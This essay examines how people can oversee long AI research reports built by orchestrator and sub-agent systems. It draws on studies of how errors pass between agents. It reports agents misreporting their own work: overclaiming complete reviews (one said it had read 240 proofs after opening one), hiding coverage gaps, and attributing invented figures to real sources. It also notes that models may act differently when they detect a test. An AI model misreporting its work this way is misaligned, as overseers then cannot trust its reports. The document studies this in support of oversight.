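# Human oversight of AI reports assembled from parts the overseer has not read

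## How a long AI report is assembled and what the overseer sees

A deep research system is an AI product that takes a question, searches the web or a set of files, and returns a long report with citations. Many of these systems divide the work among several agents, which are language models that use tools such as a search engine in a loop until they finish a task. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the question into parts (decomposition), gives each part to a sub-agent, and merges what comes back (collation). The text that a sub-agent returns is a sub-report, and the merged text is the assembled report. A handoff occurs whenever one agent's text becomes another agent's input. The overseer is the person who must accept, correct or reject the assembled report, usually without reading any of the material behind it.

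Suppose a ministry of education asks whether to extend a tutoring programme. The orchestrator divides the question among twelve sub-agents: one studies the effect on mathematics scores, another the cost per pupil, another the supply of tutors, and so on. Each sub-agent reads 20 sources of about 4,000 words each and writes a 5,000-word sub-report. The orchestrator combines the sub-reports into a 12,000-word assembled report with 300 factual claims and a recommendation. The overseer, an official, has three hours to decide whether the report can go to the minister.

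### From question to report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes in detail a commercial system, the Research feature of the company's Claude models, as it stood in June 2025. The company also published example prompts from the system, which are the standing instructions each agent receives, and the blogger ArthurChiao keeps an archived copy. The live prompts may have changed since.

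The orchestrator starts with the user's question and writes a research plan, which it saves to a separate memory because a model can hold only so much text at once. Above 200,000 tokens (word fragments, equivalent to very roughly 150,000 English words), the system truncates what the model has in view, and the plan could be lost. No single agent with that limit could view all 960,000 words of the ministry's 240 sources at once, which is a large part of the case for splitting the work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents beat a lone Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test, and attributes the advantage of such systems mainly to the amount of text they process. That same volume of text makes the report difficult to oversee.

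Next, the orchestrator writes a brief for each sub-agent with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. Early versions of the orchestrator wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. A poor brief can leave a gap in the research before any agent has searched for anything, and the finished report may not show it. If none of the ministry's twelve briefs mentions pupils who dropped out of tutoring, the report may not mention them either.

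After receiving its brief, each sub-agent searches, opens pages, evaluates them and searches again before returning its sub-report. The prompt in ArthurChiao's copy usually calls for five to ten tool calls, with a limit of 20 calls and about 100 sources. It also calls for a condensed report that flags speculation and any conflict the sub-agent could not resolve. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build their own agents on Claude explains that searches and their results remain inside the sub-agent and "only its final message returns to the parent". The system can still keep a trace, which is a record of searches, opened files and messages. Traces are meant for engineers, and Anthropic uses them to find out why agents fail, but the orchestrator writes from the sub-reports.

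Once it has the sub-reports, the orchestrator decides whether to commission more research, and then writes the assembled report itself. Under its prompt, it may not delegate the writing, and it should do its own research only where the sub-agents have left a critical question open or where it is best placed to do the work. Where findings conflict, it has to choose by recency, consistency with other facts and its "best judgment". Much like the official at the ministry, it rules on claims whose sources it has mostly not opened. The finished report may then contain one confident sentence on a point where two sub-reports disagreed.

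A separate agent adds the citations last. The orchestrator delivers its text without any, and the citation agent receives that text with the source documents and returns it with citations added. According to the prompt, the system then strips the citations out, compares the remainder with the original and rejects the result if a single character differs. Anthropic writes that this step "ensures all claims are properly attributed to their sources", but the prompt cannot ensure this. The citation agent is instructed to cite only where a source directly supports the claim, and to leave common knowledge uncited. When it finds no support for a sentence, it can withhold a citation, but it cannot correct the sentence, delete it or attach a warning. A reader of the finished report therefore cannot tell whether an uncited sentence needed no source or the agent looked for one and found none. A citation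 shows that the citation agent judged a document to match the claim, but not where the orchestrator got the claim.

The material gets shorter at every handoff. The sub-reports are a sixteenth the length of the ministry's sources, and the assembled report is a fifth the length of the sub-reports, so the official receives one word for every 80 that the sub-agents read. Anthropic warns of a "game of telephone" and suggests that sub-agents save some outputs, such as code or reports, as files and pass the orchestrator a reference, so that less is lost in retelling.

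### Other systems, and what has changed since 2025

This basic design is common. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, one component condenses web pages, researcher agents write notes, and an orchestrator produces the report. AI-Q also has a planner agent that drafts the outline, while the MS-Agent orchestrator plans before any search and leaves the first draft to a "reporter" agent that writes one chapter at a time. In AI-Q, the researchers include citations in their notes and the orchestrator has to preserve them, whereas in Anthropic's design the citation agent has to find them.

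In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the model that writes or edits the final report is stronger than the one that reads the material from the web, so good writing in the report is poor evidence to an overseer that the sources were read well. AI-Q runs its orchestrator on GPT-5.2 and its researchers on a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano 30B. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 for the orchestrator that edits the report, GPT-5 mini for the reporter that drafts it, and GPT-5 nano for the component that reads the web pages. TrajectoryKit uses one small model for everything.

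Newer designs use more agents and build in more checking. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic launches dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, reports that a feature released in May 2026 can run tens to hundreds of sub-agents in parallel within one session. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes a research tool built on that feature, which gathers sources, "adversarially verifies their claims" and only then writes a cited report. The verification step probably removes some errors that the 2025 design would have missed. But agents do this step too, and the overseer can't tell from the final report how well they did it.

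### What reaches the overseer

According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page for the company's own research product, the user can edit the research plan before work starts, follow progress, interrupt, and change which sources the system may use. The finished report opens with a table of contents, a list of the sources used and an activity history, which is a kind of trace. The ministry's official could see from the plan that nobody had assigned the question of dropouts, and from the source list whether the evidence came from evaluations or from tutoring companies' brochures. The help page does not list the intermediate notes on which any particular sentence rests among the things the user can see.

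Companies try to close this gap with citations. In its launch announcement, *Claude takes research to new places*, Anthropic promised "easy-to-check citations so you can trust Claude's findings". A link makes one claim easy to check, but the official has 300 links, and somebody still has to do the checking that is supposed to justify the trust.

### Coherence, faithfulness and truth

The official can ask whether the tutoring report is coherent, whether it is faithful to the sub-reports, and whether the sub-reports are true. The report is coherent if its parts agree with one another and the recommendation follows from the findings on the page. It is faithful if it contains only what the sub-reports support.

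Each question requires different documents. The official can judge whether the assembled report is coherent by reading it alone, but has to compare it with the sub-reports to judge whether it is faithful to them. To judge whether the sub-reports are true, the official needs at least their sources and some reason to believe those sources.

The official can check whether the final report is coherent by reading it, but coherence doesn't show that its figures are correct. If the sub-report on mathematics gives the benefit of tutoring as two extra months of progress, and the assembled report gives it as three in the summary, the main text and the cost calculation, the official can't detect the change from the text alone, because the report would read equally well with "two" in all those places. The same is true of a figure that the orchestrator copied correctly from a sub-agent that had misread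 its source. A contradiction between two passages does show that something is wrong, and an official who knows the research on tutoring might doubt the three-month figure. But the official commissioned the report partly because they lacked that kind of knowledge.

A sentence can also be faithful to the text it summarises but false, or the reverse. Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's sentences with the inputs that agent received, and separately check whether the cited sources support the final claim. In one AI-Q run, the search component summarised web pages about a new United States Space Force office for the region between the Earth and the Moon. It added commitments, found in none of the pages it had retrieved, to share tracking data with NASA and others and to feed the data into joint databases. A researcher agent repeated the database claim and attached links to real articles.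 The orchestrator then summarised the researcher's note faithfully and kept the links, so its sentence appeared well cited even though none of the linked articles supported it.

The reverse happened with a sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food safety. The sentence was unfaithful because the AI-Q orchestrator added points that appeared nowhere in its inputs. Yet some of those points do appear in the article it cited, perhaps because the model was trained on it. An official who compared the two reports only with their sub-reports would have flagged material in this one that the source contains and passed a fabrication in the Space Force report.

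Reading a report for coherence tests whether its sentences agree, but the assumptions behind them may still conflict. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), who work for a company with a rival design to promote, define coherence as "the quality of forming a unified whole". They point out that sub-agents cannot see one another's work. If one assumes that the financial year ends in December and another assumes March, the orchestrator receives both sets of figures but cannot see the conflict. A report that prints both sets without their year-ends will look consistent.

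### Approving a report and correcting a system

Oversight can serve two purposes, and what counts as good enough depends on the purpose. The official approves or rejects one output. Other people judge outputs to provide a training signal, which developers use to adjust a model so that it produces more of what the judges preferred.

Anthropic's account includes a simple case of oversight aimed at the system. Human testers noticed that early agents chose content farms, websites written to rank high in search results, over academic papers and other authoritative sources that ranked lower. The company then added guidance on source quality to the prompts. This changed the instructions and not the model, so it was not training, but as in training, a judgement about some reports improved later ones. Anthropic also had a language model grade outputs between 0 and 1 for factual accuracy, citation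 accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools, at first on only about 20 test questions.

A judge who supplies a training signal can make scattered mistakes without doing much harm, because they tend to cancel out over many verdicts. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the judges read only final texts, they reward coherence whether or not the content is true, and training on their verdicts will favour reports that read well. The official, by contrast, depends on a single report, which may have the cost per pupil wrong even if the system is right on average, but the official can ask for the sub-reports behind this one decision. Research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided, developed largely around training, and its results do not automatically apply to somebody who has one document to sign.

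### Three hours

The obvious remedy is to read everything. At an assumed 250 words a minute, the ministry's material would take this long:

| Text | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled report | 12,000 words | 48 minutes |
| 12 sub-reports | 60,000 words | 4 hours |
| 240 sources | 960,000 words | 64 hours |

The official has three hours, which is not enough to read even the sub-reports alone. Reading the assembled report once leaves 132 minutes, enough to read six of the twelve sub-reports or eight of the 240 sources, or to spend 26 seconds on each of the 300 claims.

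These times cover only reading, and comparing texts is slower. Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students check single sentences from AI-Q reports against the notes behind them, and told them they didn't need to open any web pages. A sentence took about ten minutes on average. The students also marked the passages they relied on, so a less thorough check could be faster. At their pace, the official would need 50 hours to check all 300 claims for faithfulness, and could check 13 in the 132 minutes.

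## How errors enter when sub-reports are merged

Suppose one of the ministry's sources is an evaluation of tutoring in secondary schools. It reports that pupils made two extra months of progress in mathematics. The next sentence explains that this result covers only the half of pupils who completed the course, but a search tool returns only the first sentence. The mathematics sub-agent reads that snippet beside others, some about younger children, and writes in its sub-report that primary pupils made two extra months of progress, with a link to the evaluation. The orchestrator rewrites this as "Tutoring adds two months of progress in primary mathematics" and leaves out the link.

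"Two months" is correct at every stage, but the claim lost a caveat when the search tool cut the snippet, gained a false detail when the sub-agent combined its sources, and lost its citation when the orchestrator wrote the report. The official can see that the citation is missing, but to notice the other two changes they would have to find the evaluation without a link and read it.

### How much survives several handoffs

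In a simple model, each handoff leaves a claim intact with probability f, independently of the others, so the claim survives k handoffs with probability f^k. With f = 0.95 and four handoffs, that probability is about 0.815, and about 56 of the official's 300 claims would arrive damaged. To deliver 95% of the claims intact over four handoffs, each handoff would have to preserve about 98.7% of them.

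Real errors break the assumption of independence, because some claims are more likely to survive rewriting than others. A headline figure, for example, is probably more likely to survive four rewrites than the condition that qualifies it. Suppose half of all claims always survive, and the other half survive each handoff with probability 0.9. The average survival rate at the first handoff is still 0.95. But after ten handoffs 67% of the claims remain, rather than the 60% the formula predicts, because as the less durable claims are lost, a growing share of those left are ones that always survive.

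Errors also cluster. A sub-agent that misreads an important source can damage every claim it draws from it, and different sub-agents can make related errors if they share a model or a source. Clustering leaves the average of 56 damaged claims unchanged but widens the spread, so one report might contain hardly any and another 150. The average is therefore a poor estimate of the number in the one report the official has.

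*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how documents degrade when a model edits them repeatedly. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 professional fields. Every task consists of an edit and its reverse. In one, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any change in content is damage. The researchers chained ten of these round trips together. They wrote a scoring program for each field that ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g.

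After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the strongest models of early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost 25% of the content on average. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. If one round trip counts as one handoff, the scores can serve as a rough test of the formula:

| Model | Score after one round trip | f^10 predicts | Score after ten round trips |
|---|---|---|---|
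| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

The formula overestimates the loss for all four models. It also does not distinguish GPT 5 from Kimi K2.5, which started with nearly equal scores but finished 16 points apart.

About 80% of the total loss came from a few large failures, which were round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points. GPT 5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its runs. Its average loss in the first round trip was 5.7%, but because losses were concentrated in these failures, few documents lost close to that amount.

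Tasks that involved splitting and merging were among the hardest for GPT 5.2, the model used for that analysis. Longer documents, more edits and irrelevant files in the model's context all increased the damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which leaves no gap for an overseer to notice.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* has since warned against reading too much into these figures, describing the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool, not a measure of overall capability or of what users experience. The agents with tools had only a simplified set-up, nobody checked the work between steps, and Python code degraded by less than 1% on average. Microsoft adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, but gives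 no figures. A research report also goes through far fewer than 20 rewrites. But the models in DELEGATE-52 had the complete document and no need to shorten it, whereas an orchestrator has to leave out most of its material.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

DELEGATE-52 measures how much a document loses, but it can't show which agent in a research system causes the loss. Hirsch and colleagues tried to identify the agents responsible in AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They ran the three systems on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question, discarding sentences that needed no citation. They tested each sentence only against the texts the agent had received. They assumed those texts were true and properly cited, so an agent that faithfully repeats a falsehood passes the test.

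A language model, GPT-5 mini, tests a sentence by first copying out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports it. If the passages together do not fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination, as the mathematics sub-agent's claim about primary pupils would be. If they do, the model sets aside any passage without a citation and checks whether the rest is still enough. If it isn't, the error is uncited input reliance. The model then checks the sentence's own citations. A sentence that has none, although its inputs had them, is an uncited output. A sentence whose citations cover only part of the support it needs has insufficient citations. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator took figures on central bank reserves from a note that cited one World Bank document, but linked to a different one.

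The test for snippets is simpler. A reviewer checks whether the original page supports the snippet as it stands, because a passage can change meaning when it is cut from its page.

The share of sampled outputs with a mistake varied enormously:

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets extracted from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Search summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
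| Researcher notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | none | none |
| Reporter's draft | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that handle one page at a time make few mistakes, but the error rate jumps when a component combines several pages. AI-Q's search summaries condense up to three pages at once, while those of MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit condense one. The model's strength also seems to matter, since TrajectoryKit does the same single-page job as MS-Agent with a different model and errs far more often. Hirsch and colleagues did not swap models within a system while keeping its design the same, so their data can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of combining pages.

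The mix of mistakes also differs between the AI-Q researcher and the orchestrator. Hallucinations make up 79% of the researcher's mistakes but only 31% of the orchestrator's. Multiplying these shares by the mistake rates gives the proportion of sampled sentences that contained something the agent's inputs did not support, about 56% for the researcher and about 10% for the orchestrator.

These percentages need a wide margin of error. To validate the automatic test, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students classify 50 AI-Q sentences by hand. Two students judged each sentence independently, and a third settled disagreements. The initial judgments agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The test matched the students' verdicts for 76% of the sentences and their supporting passages for 75%. If the students were right, the test misclassifies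 about one sentence in four. The students' instructions covered only sentences from final reports, so apparently no one checked the test on researcher notes, where it gave the 70.8% figure. Even so, a margin of this size is too small to explain the gap between 3.8% and 70.8%.

### Why most errors trace back to the orchestrator

A mistake in a researcher's note harms the overseer only if it reaches the report. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also worked backwards from the finished reports. They first measured citation recall, which is the percentage of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. They then traced each failed sentence back through the system. If the orchestrator's sentence failed the local test, they attributed the error to the orchestrator and stopped. If it passed, they tested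 the agent's text that the sentence relied on.

On this count, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports originated at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researchers, although the researchers err more than twice as often. Part of the explanation is that the orchestrator doesn't use everything the researchers write. The stopping rule also explains more of the difference than the word "originated" suggests, because the trace starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake it finds. In the tutoring example, it would stop at the missing link, record one uncited output and never reach the sub-agent's false "primary". So 84.7% is the share of failed sentences in which the orchestrator made some mistake of its own, and the researchers' notes behind those sentences may also have been wrong.

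For the official, the type of error matters more than which agent made it. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. In one case, the orchestrator paraphrased a researcher's note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and left out the link. A reader of that sentence loses time looking for the source, but someone who acts on an invented figure may make the wrong decision.

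The other two systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, fail differently. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of errors were traced to the orchestrator and 47.4% to the reporter. Nearly all the orchestrator's errors were citation faults, and some of its citations were identifiers of internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, which runs one small model throughout, 95% of errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator repeatedly attributed invented, precise statistics to real sources. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on an automatic measure of quality.

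Condensing a sub-report can also make its errors harder to spot. In one AI-Q run, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud service, including commands that do not appear in the official manual it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about schedules and kept the link to the manual. An engineer who tried the invented commands would have found the error quickly, but the final report no longer included them.

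### Two small repairs

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q, one at a time, on 50 questions. One added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The other gave the orchestrator raw snippets from the cited pages instead of the text of the researchers' notes.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
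| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |
| With snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |

Citation precision is roughly the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. The quality scores hardly changed. The recall gains of about five points are close to the standard errors of three to four points, so 50 questions are too few to rule out chance.

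The tracing results make it more credible that the instruction had an effect. Sentences without any citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. But citation faults overall fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation faults must have made up a larger share than before. An official who sees a link after every sentence therefore cannot assume that every sentence is supported. The researchers' share of the errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. Some of that rise is arithmetic, because the shares add up to 100%, but a rise would also be expected if traces that used to stop at the orchestrator now continued to the notes.

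In the tutoring example, working from snippets would probably have kept the word "primary" out of the report, but the report would still have omitted the pupils who dropped out, because the search tool had already cut the sentence about them.

### What the agents found and left out

The local test examines what an agent wrote, so it can't detect a finding the agent ignored. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) follows research tasks from the plan through the searches to the report. It tests five commercial products (Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok) and one open-source system from Salesforce on a set of 100 questions called DeepHalluBench.

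They distinguish four kinds of failure. In a grounding failure, the sources do not support a claim. In a noise-induced failure, the agent retrieves relevant evidence but neglects it. In an intent failure, the agent drifts from the user's request or ignores part of it. In a propagation failure, a later step builds on an earlier false claim.

The systems fabricated between 10% and 15% of their claims and attributed another 7% to 21% to the wrong source. Those rates are not typical of everyday use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the questions because two other research agents had failed badly on them, and rewrote the remaining 25 to have no answer.

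Their results on neglected evidence help explain how a caveat disappears. The researchers sorted the passages each system had retrieved into groups of similar ones. Among the groups most relevant to the question, the systems ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones, and all six systems ignored a larger share of the small groups. The systems also made more use of passages they found early than of those they found later. If a dozen articles repeat the headline result on tutoring and one study follows the pupils who dropped out, a system is more likely to ignore that study, even when it is just as relevant.

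Zhan and colleagues also describe a "domino effect", in which early errors cause later ones. In Gemini's and OpenAI's products, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an early error has more later steps to connect with. If errors were spread evenly across a run, and each had the same small chance of connecting to any later step, about 56% of chains would start in the first third. Direct propagation was also rare in the five systems whose plans the researchers could see, where between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned steps relied on an earlier false claim.

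### Failures that stay with the sub-agent

Sub-agents can also fail to mention that a search went wrong. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that searched the web itself with an orchestrator that had to send each question to a sub-agent and saw only the final answer. The questions had short, checkable answers, such as a book's publication year or a country's economic growth in a given year. The researchers used four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in each run the orchestrator and its sub-agents used the same model.

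The single agent and the orchestrator were each right 77% of the time about facts from before the models' training data ended. For newer facts, the single agent was right 75% of the time and the orchestrator 66%. Letting the orchestrator choose whether to delegate did not help, as its accuracy on newer facts was 64%.

Errors may enter when a sub-agent is refused access to a web page and its answer doesn't mention the refusal. A single agent sees the refusal and can look elsewhere, but an orchestrator that isn't told about it has no reason to try another source. In some runs, the orchestrator sent out the same request again and met the same obstacle. When a site refused access, single agents answered 73% of the affected items correctly, against 54% under compulsory delegation and 52% under optional delegation. These percentages cover different sets of items, so they don't isolate the effect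 of the missing information.

Stojanovska and colleagues tried telling sub-agents to report pages they could not open when answering the questions about economic growth in 2025. Under compulsory delegation, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it achieved as a single agent. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, fell from 73% to 64%. A sub-agent that falsely claims to have read a blocked page is a separate and more serious problem than one that doesn't mention the page.

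Errors can also enter when a model passes a request to a sub-agent. When GPT-5 had to find the publication year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it told its sub-agent to look up the Lord Huron song of that name. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015. Testing the sub-agent alone would not reveal the error, because it answered the question it received. When GPT-5 was required to delegate, it often added what kind of work a title referred to. These additions were right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for new ones. An official who asks about a recent policy has the same reason to worry about the instructions sent to sub-agents.

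The orchestrator sometimes discards a correct answer. One sub-agent correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator thought the year was 2022 and wrote in its reasoning, "Subagent is wrong." This happened with no more than 0.3% of correct answers.

These results seem to contradict Anthropic's internal test, in which a multi-agent system far outperformed a single agent, but the tasks differ. A handful of short, unrelated facts fits easily in one model's context, so a single agent lost nothing by working alone, whereas no single agent with the 2025 limit could hold the ministry's 240 sources. The models in the study also date from 2025. Its results are best read as showing a drawback of delegation, which may be acceptable when the material is too large for one agent.

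### Assumptions that sub-agents cannot compare

A merged report can be wrong even if every sub-agent reads its sources correctly and reports everything it found. Suppose the sub-agent on costs reports that tutoring costs €400 per pupil enrolled, and the mathematics sub-agent reports two extra months of progress per pupil who completed the course. The orchestrator divides the first figure by the second and writes that a month of progress costs €200. If half the pupils dropped out and gained nothing, the true cost is €400. Both inputs are accurate and can carry correct citations. The error arises because the two sub-agents used "pupil" for different groups, just as the sub-agents in the example from Vijayaraghavan and colleagues used different financial years.

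*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) is an early statement of the problem: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." Yan, who works at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, gives the example of building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. One sub-agent builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that neither looks nor moves like the original, and a final agent has to combine them. Anyone who sees the game will notice the mismatch, but someone who reads "€200 per month of progress" in a report will see nothing out of place.

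Yan recommended that agents share their full traces, not only their messages. The orchestrator or the sub-agent on costs could then see from the mathematics sub-agent's trace that half the pupils had dropped out. But as Stojanovska and colleagues point out, passing on complete traces loses the saving in text that justified delegation. The traces of the ministry's twelve sub-agents would include much of the text of its sources.

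Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, took a more favourable view of a narrower design, in which several agents contribute information but only one writes. In Anthropic's research system, for example, the orchestrator writes the whole report. A single writer can keep the style and argument consistent, but this helps the tutoring report less, because a sub-agent that only reads still chooses a definition when it picks a figure. Yan describes a company's experience with its own products and gives no measurements on this point. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports similar trouble among teams that gave planning, execution and review to separate agents, which "suffered from lost context at each handoff".

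According to Yan, agents still assume that their sub-agents share their knowledge, and sub-agents do not pass messages to one another through their manager unless developers build that in. He lists as an open problem how a sub-agent can report a discovery that should change the others' work. At the ministry, the mathematics sub-agent may learn that half the pupils dropped out, while the costs sub-agent is still dividing costs by the number who enrolled.

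## Reports that claim more work than was done

Suppose the ministry's report states that the agents reviewed 240 sources and found no evidence that tutoring lowers school attendance. The official can learn something from that lack of evidence if the agents opened all 240, but very little if they opened only 30. An official who reads the sub-reports can at least see which studies they discuss, but one who doesn't has only the assembled report's account of what the agents read.

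A report can mislead even when every fact in it is true. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, describe an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra that had to decide whether a payments program was ready for release. The agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but most readers would conclude that it had read the whole program. Compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and the agent never opened 85 of the 221. It missed two of the four defects the researchers had planted, one of them in a file it hadn't opened.

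An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own trace shows it did not do. The definition does not require intent to deceive, and the agent's conclusions may be right. Knowing the subject does not help an official detect a false statement about what the agent read, because only the trace contradicts it. The payments review was an omission rather than an overclaim, because the agent never wrote that it had read every file. Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and overclaims as misleading.

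### How often agents overclaim

To measure this, Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file reviews. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the settings of a cloud infrastructure (100 files), check the payments program (221 files), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files) and plan about the next two weeks of a software team's work from its backlog (519 documents). Each task called for a one-page brief and an explanation of how the agent had scoped its review. Unlike the ministry's sources, each set of files fit in a single agent's context. The largest set took up 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, so those agents could have read everything.

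The eight proprietary models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and each ran in its maker's command-line software. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each review 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three reviews of code. This left 1,140 runs.

The test for whether an agent had touched a file was lenient. A file counted as touched if the agent or a sub-agent saw one line that appeared in no other file, even in a search result. When a run left files untouched, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final message and report with the list of those files and classified the agent as admitting the gap, not mentioning it or claiming a complete review.

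| Review | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap left out | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs their reports misled the reader. The rate for individual models ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all in full. But Claude Opus 5 once reported honestly that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line, and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

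Only 366 of the 988 reviews that mentioned no gap had touched every file; another 152 reviews did mention a gap. On these tasks, an overseer who assumed a review was complete because it mentioned no gap would have been wrong 63% of the time.

Searching a large program selectively can be sensible, and Smyth and colleagues accept it when the agent discloses it. The prompt had asked how the agent scoped its review, so an agent that left out the gap also failed to answer a direct question. Some readers might still not count an omission as misleading if nobody expects the agent to open every file. Without the omissions, the share of incomplete runs that misled the reader falls to 52.8%. The AI judge could also be wrong. When the researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them, which makes it consistent but not necessarily correct.

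### What the untouched files contained

Runs that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. The two groups had different mixes of tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it and 1.8% of the time when they had not, so the misses came mostly from unread lines and not from the false claim. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of them were proof reviews with hard-to-find defects, but readers of those reports at least knew that the agent might have missed something.

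Touching every file did not guarantee a careful review either. Of the runs that did, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all, although it had seen only 57% of their lines. OverclaimBench does not count this as an overclaim.

An agent can also read a defect without noticing it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. It reported that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written proof. A sub-agent that knows what tutoring studies usually find could make the same mistake when it reads a study with a different result.

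These percentages should not be applied directly to the ministry's report. OverclaimBench has only five scenarios, none of which involves searching the web. Smyth and colleagues made them demanding, with nested folders and evidence spread over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or Anthropic's models generally. But the rates in ordinary use could also be higher, because models may behave better when they detect signs of a test.

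Other benchmarks suggest that the problem extends beyond file reviews. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents pursue cases on behalf of patients. They clearly claimed completion in 717 final summaries, but 233 of these (32%) came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 computing tasks that an agent running on the Kimi K3 model had failed. The agent wrote a final report on 35 of them, and in all 35 it stated that it had verified every requirement.

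### What delegation changes

Sub-agents should make complete coverage easier, because each has less to read. To test this, Smyth and colleagues ran the five reviews another 1,200 times with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. The prompt required the agent to delegate substantial parts of the work to sub-agents in half the runs and prohibited this in the other half.

| | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
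|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews that touched every file | 258 of 600 | 405 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 of 600 | 12 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that hid the gap | 276 of 600 | 183 of 600 |

Delegation improved the work considerably and reduced the number of misleading reviews, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that hid the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. With delegation, this share ranged from 83% to 100% across the six models. The 83% is for Claude Opus 5 and represents five reviews out of six, so it could easily have come out differently.

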